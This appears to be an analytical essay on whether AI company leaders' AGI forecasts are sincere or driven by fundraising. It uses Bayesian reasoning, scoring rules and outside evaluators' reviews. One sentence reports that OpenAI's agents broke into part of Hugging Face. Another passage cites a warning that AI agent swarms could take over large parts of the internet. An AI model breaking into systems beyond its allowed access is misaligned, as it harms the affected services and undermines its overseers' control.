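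Seeing results a few months early can still move a long-range forecast by years if it changes the forecaster's view of the trend. Suppose AGI is five doublings of some measure away. An insider who has seen a new training method cut the doubling time from eight months to four will predict a date 20 months earlier than an outsider would, without exaggerating. Such private information could explain a difference of a year or two between leaders and well-informed outsiders. It is a less convincing explanation for a difference of twenty years, especially since company staff who took part in the surveys had some of the same information.

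### Statements from before there was a stake

If a company's interests shaped its leader's views, those views should have changed when the leader acquired a stake in it. Alexander (2026) uses this reasoning in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* to argue against the charge that AI companies warn of catastrophe to promote themselves. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed the danger of superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer about its safety team, then just him and one colleague. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate.

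This is good evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere, but it doesn't show when he expected superintelligence to arrive. Someone who thought in 2013 that it would arrive in 2070 could have had the same conversation. To find out whether running Anthropic changed his forecasts, we would need to compare a date he gave in 2013 or 2017 with the ones he gave in 2025.

Sincere fear of AI could even motivate people to exaggerate how soon breakthroughs will come. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone, and that governments act only on urgent threats, has a reason to say 2028 while privately expecting 2033. Proof that their fear is sincere therefore doesn't prove that they believe the date they give.

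At the end of 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up about a year old, Shane Legg wrote that his forecast for AGI was unchanged, with a mean of 2028. After Google bought the company in 2014, he no longer had to persuade investors to keep it alive. If the need to raise money had been making his forecast earlier, we would expect the date to have moved later after the sale, but he still gives AGI even odds by 2028. However, he may be reluctant to abandon a date he has been associated with for more than a decade.

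AI leaders with a financial stake don't always predict early breakthroughs or warn of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried about catastrophe, according to Alexander. In October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. But he may have incentives too. He argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence and has proposed a different design, so he could benefit from doubts about his competitors' progress.

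### People who left

People who leave an AI company and give up their shares lose the most obvious financial reason to predict early breakthroughs. If that reason had been shaping their forecasts, their predicted dates should move later after they leave.

Daniel Kokotajlo's financial incentives did not change what he said about AI, at least not for long. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. A year later he published *AI 2027* as its lead author. His median forecast for highly capable AI moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, but throughout that time he expected it sooner than most surveyed researchers did. Because he risked so much money to remain free to criticise OpenAI, his refusal is strong evidence that he believes what he says about AI.

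Kokotajlo's case is weaker evidence about the people who stayed. Staff who expect dangerous AI within a few years have more reason to resign publicly in protest than those who expect it in 2060, so the outspoken leavers would have early dates whether or not their former colleagues exaggerated. Kokotajlo also has new incentives, since he runs a forecasting group that would attract less attention if AGI were forty years away. And he formed many of his views inside OpenAI, so they could still reflect his colleagues' optimism.

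Alexander gives other examples. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in equity, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Paul Christiano, Amodei's former colleague on OpenAI's safety team, left in 2021 and later put the chance of doom at 50/50 "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level". Christiano's estimate doesn't depend on when such systems arrive, so it isn't evidence of whether a stake in OpenAI had affected his timelines.

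Alexander argues that experts inside the companies are no more alarmed than those outside. Grace and colleagues found the same in their 2023 survey, where the median researchers in industry and academia both put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 percent. Alexander's essay is a good answer to people who think the companies invented the danger to sell their products, but it doesn't address whether leaders make the danger or the benefits sound closer than they believe they are.

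### Two accounts from one company

A leader who overstates to impress one audience may give another a more cautious account. A possible example is Google DeepMind, which in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

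In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International described as DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

Both accounts could be true, although they sound contradictory and an interview about fast releases is a natural place to make AI's contribution sound large. If "recursive self-improvement" just means that AI helps to build its successors, AI that writes most of the code is a major factor. The capability index could still rise at its old rate if progress was getting harder and AI's help only offset the added difficulty. The company also released two more Gemini 4 models between the report and the interview, so its leaders may have had new evidence. Neither account included a date for a breakthrough.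 A much better test would be to ask one leader whether a breakthrough will happen by a specific date, once in front of investors and once in front of legislators, within the same week.

METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to do that, though a risk report has different readers from a sales presentation.

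Private messages would be the most direct evidence. Lawsuits can make a company's emails public, but an email is useful only if it predicts a date, preferably for the same event the sender was discussing in public at the time. The recipient matters too, because a founder writing privately to a donor or investor may still be trying to raise money.

People's recollections of private meetings are less reliable and often lack dates. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired as OpenAI's policy adviser in 2017, told the *New Yorker* about presenting the company's executives with ideas for avoiding an arms race. He recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If his recollection is accurate, Brockman was clearly thinking about money, but it doesn't show when he expected AGI to arrive.

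### Do dates move when a company raises money?

If fundraising affects what AI leaders say, the dates they predict for breakthroughs should move earlier before their company sells shares, when they gain most from overstatement, and gradually move later again after the sale.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications to list their shares. That month they discussed when AI would be able to design and train its successors with little human help. Anthropic called this plausible but uncertain. OpenAI predicted it would happen by March 2028, according to Daily Sabah.

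OpenAI's date didn't change when the company filed, although the timing looks suspicious. In October 2025, it had already named March 2028 as its target for a fully automated AI researcher. The confidence behind the date may have changed, since OpenAI's chief scientist had originally called it an internal goal that might be quite wrong. Either OpenAI had become more confident or the newspaper had reported a target as a forecast. Anthropic's dates became vaguer as its listing approached, the opposite of what we would expect if it were simply overstating, although legal caution would also make them vaguer.

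Critics accused both companies of acting in their own interests. Daily Sabah quotes Gary Marcus as calling their talk of a possible slowdown "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash", though he was talking about proposals for international coordination, not about dates. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of spreading fear so that regulation would push its competitors aside. Almost anything the companies said about the future could be explained as an attempt either to reassure the public or to frighten it, so neither accusation is much help in judging their dates unless critics use it to predict in advance which way those dates will move.

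*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a more general theory. Ordinary hype rises quickly and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" lasts longer because it promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite future time, so nobody can yet check the promise. Vague promises are also easier to revise, because a company can redefine "general intelligence" in a way it couldn't redefine "insulin". The paper analyses public statements and documents, and doesn't measure whether forecast dates shift with funding. Its theory fits a phrase such as "within a few years" better than it fits Anthropic's 2025 forecast of late 2026 or early 2027, which can soon be checked.

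These arguments all rely on selected statements or single episodes. A systematic study could follow the method that Rogers and Stocken used for earnings forecasts, and compare forecasts made with and without a strong motive:

- Researchers would collect every dated prediction by the leaders of perhaps ten companies, including those in interviews, letters to investors and testimony to legislators.
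- People who didn't know the companies' finances would record the event, the date and the stated confidence for each one.
- The researchers would then compare each leader's dates in the months before a share sale with the same leader's dates at other times.
- They would ask a group of outside experts about the same events in the same months, to separate the effect of fundraising from the effect of news about AI.

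The outside group is needed because a successful new model can lead to both a funding round and an honest change of forecast. If leaders and outsiders both moved their dates a year earlier after the model came out, the funding round probably didn't cause the leaders' change.

Such a study would need a lot of statements. Suppose a leader's dates typically vary by a year and a half from one interview to the next, because of different wording and passing moods. With 20 statements from fundraising periods and 20 from other times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

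1.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.47 years

A shift would have to be about twice that, or nearly a year, to stand out clearly from chance. To detect a six-month shift as clearly, the researchers would need about 72 statements of each kind, and more if interviews often repeat each other. The largest AI companies also raise money so often that there may be few periods without fundraising. Researchers could also study companies that go public, because founders usually can't sell their shares for some months after the listing. The end of that period is fixed in advance, so if founders' predicted dates became earlier just before it, research news would be an unlikely explanation.

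### Spending as evidence of belief

The companies whose leaders talk about AGI are also spending heavily on it, which they might not do if those leaders privately thought it was far off. Sarma and colleagues put the yearly AI investment of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion, and later plans were larger still. The most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade, so the four companies were spending about 600 times its total funding in a single year. Sarma and colleagues see this spending as an implicit forecast by people with something to lose.

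They also give reasons for caution. The companies that invest the most are often the ones that name the earliest dates, so counting both as evidence may mean counting one belief twice. A company may also spend because it fears that a competitor will get there first. And a few very large companies may have so much cash, and so few other attractive places to put it, that the size of the investment says little about their expectations. (Models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting of the review, with RAND's researchers directing and checking it.)

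A chief executive who fears falling behind could approve heavy spending on data centres while believing that AGI would probably take decades. For example, a company might stand to lose $1 trillion in value if a rival built AGI first, and be able to prevent this by spending $100 billion on data centres. Even if the data centres had no other use, the spending would be worthwhile if AGI had more than a 10 percent chance of arriving in time to matter. If the company could earn back $80 billion by using them for ordinary products, the net cost would be $20 billion and a 2 percent chance would be enough.

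A company can invest heavily in AI without publicly predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Microsoft was already OpenAI's main backer when its CEO, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he wasn't worried about AGI. Heavy spending is evidence against the extreme view that leaders think AI will never matter much and are only pretending otherwise. But it can't show whether a leader who predicts AGI in 2028 privately expects it then or in 2035, because chips bought today lose much of their value within a few years and have to pay for themselves mostly through existing products.

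### Overstatement, understatement and sincerity

AI leaders who predict early AGI seem more likely to believe it than to be inventing it. Legg kept his date when he no longer needed investors, Kokotajlo still expected AI to advance quickly after leaving OpenAI, and Metaculus forecasters with no company to promote predicted a date only a year later than the leaders did. Selection could explain all of this, since people who already expect AGI early may be more likely to work on AI or forecast it.

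A smaller overstatement would be almost impossible to detect from this evidence. If a leader privately expected AGI in 2030 but told everyone 2028, the two-year gap would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences in forecasters' definitions, information and temperament. Detecting it would require either the leader's private estimate or a large study of how public estimates change.

There is even less evidence about whether leaders understate how close AGI is, partly because those who want it to seem far away can avoid naming a date. METR's judgement of Anthropic's August report is the clearest sign of understatement so far. But that report was about the speed of research, not a date, and Anthropic has since admitted that it had been slow to notice acceleration in the past, so honest error is at least as likely as a deliberate choice.

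Incentives may also have influenced a sincere forecast. A founder whose expectations had shifted through motivated reasoning would sincerely give the same date to investors, in private emails and after resigning.

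## How much should a leader's prediction change one's own forecast?

A leader's prediction is only as informative as the gap between how often he or she would make it when it is true and how often when it is false. Suppose a listener gives a breakthrough a 10 percent chance of happening within a year. If it is coming, the head of the company working on it would say "within a year" with probability 0.8. If it isn't, optimism or the need for investors would still produce the same statement with probability 0.4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

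P(coming | leader says so) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 18 percent

In a hundred such cases, the breakthrough is coming in 10. The leader predicts it in 8 of those, and also in 36 of the 90 cases where it isn't coming, so only 8 of the 44 predictions are true. The leader makes no prediction in the other 56 cases, and the breakthrough is coming in 2 of them, so the lack of a prediction lowers the estimate from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

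Statisticians call 0.8 divided by 0.4 the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9. If a talkative leader doesn't make the usual prediction, the odds fall by a factor of three, so the silence is stronger evidence than the prediction would have been. This holds only if the leader had an occasion to speak and wasn't hiding a result from rivals.

If the leader would say "within a year" whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 10 percent. In an online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one commenter took roughly this view of car company chiefs and wouldn't count their forecasts as serious data. Another would neither ignore them nor defer to them completely. A sincere leader who knows nothing that the listener doesn't will also make the same prediction in both cases, so a ratio of 1 doesn't imply dishonesty. If the leader would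 say "within a year" only 5 percent of the time when it was false, the ratio is 16 and the estimate rises to 64 percent.

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely for a real person, but the person's past predictions help in estimating them. Musk has been predicting self-driving cars within a year or two for about a decade, so another such prediction from him should change one's forecast very little.

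### Changed dates, costly statements and specific milestones

A leader's habitual optimism affects every date he or she gives, so it largely cancels out when we compare two of those dates. If someone has said "two years away" since 2023 and now says "six months", the change may reflect new evidence from inside the company or a new incentive, such as a coming share sale. Listeners learn most from a change of date when the speaker's incentives have stayed the same.

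In September 2026, two months before Anthropic's flotation, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. According to Business Standard, he had not thought this made much sense when others proposed it in 2023. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to help build its successors. Eight weeks later, METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic from the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that the news surprised so many people, since insiders had been saying it loudly for some time. Anyone who had dismissed Amodei's statement as pre-flotation marketing would have been wrong, but he was describing current progress, which is easier to get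 right than the date of a future breakthrough.

A statement against the speaker's interest has a high likelihood ratio because people rarely say false things that harm themselves, but it can be hard to tell whether a statement really does harm the speaker. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He also wrote that AI might be able to build its own successor "in the near future". Anthropic seems to believe this warning, since it accepted the delay while racing other companies.

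Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The shares also rose about 7 percent that morning, but the announcement may have had little to do with it because index funds had to buy them the same day. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence of a delay than the announcement.

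Specific milestones are informative for a similar reason. Almost any optimist might say "AGI by 2028", but few people would say "by June, our system will finish half of a fixed set of month-long research projects without help" unless they had seen it come close. If a leader would make that prediction with probability 0.3 when it is true and 0.02 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 15, and a 10 percent estimate rises to 63 percent. The milestone also needs a probability. Amodei gave none when he warned, according to Business Standard, that without enough safeguards AI *could* within six to twelve months be capable of directing swarms of agents that take over large parts of the internet.

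### Stretching the horizon

When a leader's dates are usually too early, a listener can multiply the next predicted wait by the typical ratio of actual to predicted waits in the leader's past predictions. If events that a leader expected after 6, 10 and 12 months came after 9, 15 and 24, the ratios are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so a new prediction of 12 months becomes about 18. Todd's reading of leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months is a rule of this kind.

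The method works only if a forecaster's errors consistently run in one direction, and some forecasters' errors don't. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked predictions for a dozen milestones by AI researchers surveyed in 2016, and found that six were too early and six too late. Multiplying all their timelines by any one number would have improved some predictions and worsened others.

A factor fitted to a fast period can also fail in a slow one. Suppose a milestone needs 12 points of progress on some index. A leader who expects 24 points a year predicts it will take six months, but progress runs at 12 points a year, so it takes a year and the stretch factor is 2. If progress then slows to 6 points a year and the leader still expects 24, the next such milestone takes two years, and the factor should have been 4. Changes of this size do happen. Epoch AI dates a near-doubling in the pace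 of progress to April 2024. Todd's rule comes from the fast period since then, so a return to the earlier pace could roughly double the waits.

For an event that never comes, no factor is large enough. Such events also drop out of the calculation, because there is no actual wait to divide. Suppose a leader has made ten predictions, of which six came true after one and a half times the predicted wait and four will never come true. The six give a factor of 1.5, which looks quite respectable. A better correction includes the chance of failure:

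P(event within t) = (1 − q) × F(t/s)

Here F gives the leader's own probability for each horizon, s is the stretch factor and q is the chance that the event never happens. If the leader gives even odds within a year, s is 1.5 and q is 0.4, the listener should give the event a 30 percent chance of happening within 18 months and no more than a 60 percent chance of ever happening. The listener has to estimate q from evidence other than the predictions that came true, such as how often similar research programmes closed without a result. When a recent prediction is overdue, nobody yet knows whether the event will happen late or never.

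### When several leaders agree

If three leaders each say "within a year" and each statement has a likelihood ratio of 2, together the statements multiply the odds by eight and raise a 10 percent estimate to 47 percent. This calculation is valid only if the leaders' errors are independent. If all three are repeating one rumour, their statements count as one piece of evidence, and the estimate should rise only to 18 percent.

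Most real cases lie in between, and the correct ratio for a second leader depends on what the first has said. Suppose that once the first leader has spoken, the second would agree 95 percent of the time if the breakthrough is coming and 90 percent of the time if it isn't. The second statement has a ratio of only 1.06 and raises the estimate from 18 to 19 percent.

In September 2026, the leaders of several rival companies agreed that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Business Standard reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei's essay, with Musk saying "Dario is right". Their agreement adds less evidence than four independent conclusions would, because the other three were responding to Amodei and all four had seen the same incidents that summer, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Jakub Pachocki's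 statement adds more, because he made it on 6 September, six days before the essay, and cited OpenAI's internal results as grounds for a "strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement.

Forecasting methods can overlap in the same way. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. Todd noted that this matched other methods, but the AI Futures Project's November forecast also started from METR's estimate for Anthropic, so an error in Anthropic's figures could affect both. A listener can also double-count by starting from a Metaculus median and then adjusting it for leaders' statements that Metaculus users have already taken into account.

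### Criteria and judges

Listeners would learn more from a dated prediction if the speaker published the criteria for judging it beforehand and let someone else apply them. OpenAI both defined its research intern and judged the result. The closest the industry came to an outside judge was the expert panel that would have verified AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft, before the two companies stopped making payments depend on it.

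Publishing a threshold in advance evidently doesn't prevent disputes about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic publishes thresholds for when AI-driven research becomes fast enough to need stronger safeguards, and it decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

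Some forecasters publicly grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Publishing the misses is unusual and useful. But the 48 percent hit rate is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were, and anyone who grades their own predictions can raise the rate by choosing easier questions. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions* suggested an account on X that people could tag under any prediction to save it in a database. That would preserve the predictions, but somebody would still have to interpret them.

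A precise criterion can also fail to capture the ability it is meant to measure. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere recommends asking several overlapping questions about a vague concept and combining the answers. For "an automated researcher", these might cover the length of the projects, the share finished without help and whether outside scientists would accept the results. A company could train a system to pass any one of these tests without the underlying ability, but passing all of them that way would be harder.

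### Scores and bets

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading forecasts in which people get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower is better. If a leader gives a breakthrough an 80 percent chance within a year and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.64, while a sceptic who said 10 percent scores 0.01. If it does happen, the leader scores 0.04 and the sceptic 0.81. Now suppose the leader privately believed the chance was 30 percent. Saying 30 would have given an expected score of

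0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

and saying 80 gives 0.46. Exaggeration makes the expected score worse by the square of the distance between the stated and the believed probability, here 0.5² = 0.25.

AI leaders seldom give probabilities, and when they do, they tend to give 50 percent, as Legg does for AGI by 2028 and Hassabis does for AGI by 2030. A 50 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so neither outcome would discredit the forecaster. Companies do make more exact forecasts in private. The material Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of a future model's results, according to a list Mowshowitz quotes.

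Scores have weaknesses too. Sempere notes that they often discourage forecasters from sharing information, since helping a competitor can lower their own ranking. Scores can also take decades to reward good judgement about rare events. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 2 percent chance each year scores slightly worse, in every year without one, than someone who rules it out. A low score may also only mean that the questions were easy. Sempere cites experts who forecast slow-moving political trends 25 years ahead and scored 0.07. If 7 percent of a set of events happen, anyone who answers "7 percent" to every question will do as well without knowing anything about the individual events.

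Someone who bets money at even odds that a breakthrough will happen by 2028 presumably thinks it more likely than not, and both sides of the bet have to agree on what counts as a breakthrough. Company leaders rarely bet publicly on their own dates. They have much more money at stake in their company's shares, but those can rise in value whether or not the dates prove right.

For a very rich person, a lost bet can be cheap advertising. An extra 30 cents on the share price at the listing would have covered a lost bet of $1 million for any of Anthropic's founders. Bets on AGI have another problem, which Sempere describes for forecasting questions generally. The winnings are worth little if AI brings enormous wealth, and nobody collects them if it brings disaster. A believer can avoid this problem by taking the money first. For example, the sceptic might pay $10,000 now and get $25,000 back in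 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived. But the sceptic then has to trust the believer to repay the money, even though the believer expects the world to be unrecognisable by then.

### Published measures of AI's part in research

Many of the boldest dates rest on the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, which outsiders can check before those dates arrive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures in September 2026: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude had led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and played some part in more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If Anthropic keeps publishing the share of research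 AI performs and defines it the same way, a leader who predicts automated research by a certain year will have to explain any year in which that share doesn't rise.

Anthropic decides what "leading" a piece of work means, however, and a looser definition would raise the figure. OpenAI also publishes usage data and wants the law to require every AI company to do the same, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Ordinary changes in how a company works can make such data misleading too. When OpenAI restricted its most advanced models in August, the chips assigned to them fell by about 59 percent in a week, but other models took up most of that capacity. Someone who tracked only the restricted models would have seen a much sharper slowdown than there was.

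OpenAI and Anthropic have now also published their pretraining loss. Kaplan values it as a research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. IT之家 reports that the loss hardly changed between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, while the capability score rose from 130 to 140. A company could therefore keep a promise to hold its loss steady and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

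Staff surveys are the easiest evidence to collect but the hardest to interpret. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the figure of 12 for the productivity of Anthropic's staff came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji. People can honestly overestimate what AI does for their work. METR (2026) separates gains in speed from gains in value, because someone with a fast assistant may take on extra tasks that were never worth doing. Experiments have problems too. METR (2026) found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower in early 2025. Programmers in a later round seemed to be faster with AI, but METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part.

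Even the index behind METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic depends on assumptions about how difficult the test questions are. Brinsa notes that different assumptions move the acceleration from the published 1.9 to anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, also report METR's caveat that a company can make its present progress look faster by understating its past progress, though METR didn't accuse Anthropic of doing this.

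### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider with access to a company's private reports can compare them with its public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of that report. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the overall speedup might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

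Such access became more common in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models early in the year. In September, Altman accepted Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and said OpenAI would adopt it.

Companies still control much of what evaluators can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. In the heavily redacted November assessment of research speed, METR could at least state whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement published in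 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Not wanting to help competitors go faster is a serious reason to redact, but a company could give the same reason when hiding an embarrassing result.

A company can also influence an evaluator by choosing whom to invite and when, even if it censors nothing. KSL reports that METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies provide the access and free use of models that it needs. An evaluator that expects to need both again next year has a reason to be tactful. Anthropic plans to admit several evaluators from different organisations, which would make each of them less dependent on being invited back.

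Evaluators can't confirm a date that depends on research nobody has done yet. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident. Evaluators could, however, check whether a leader believes the date. Each quarter, a company could give them its internal forecasts, sealed until the dates have passed, along with its leaders' public statements from the same months. If the chief executive publicly said 2028 while the company planned for 2033, the difference would eventually become known, and knowing that in advance might be enough to make leaders keep the two dates close.
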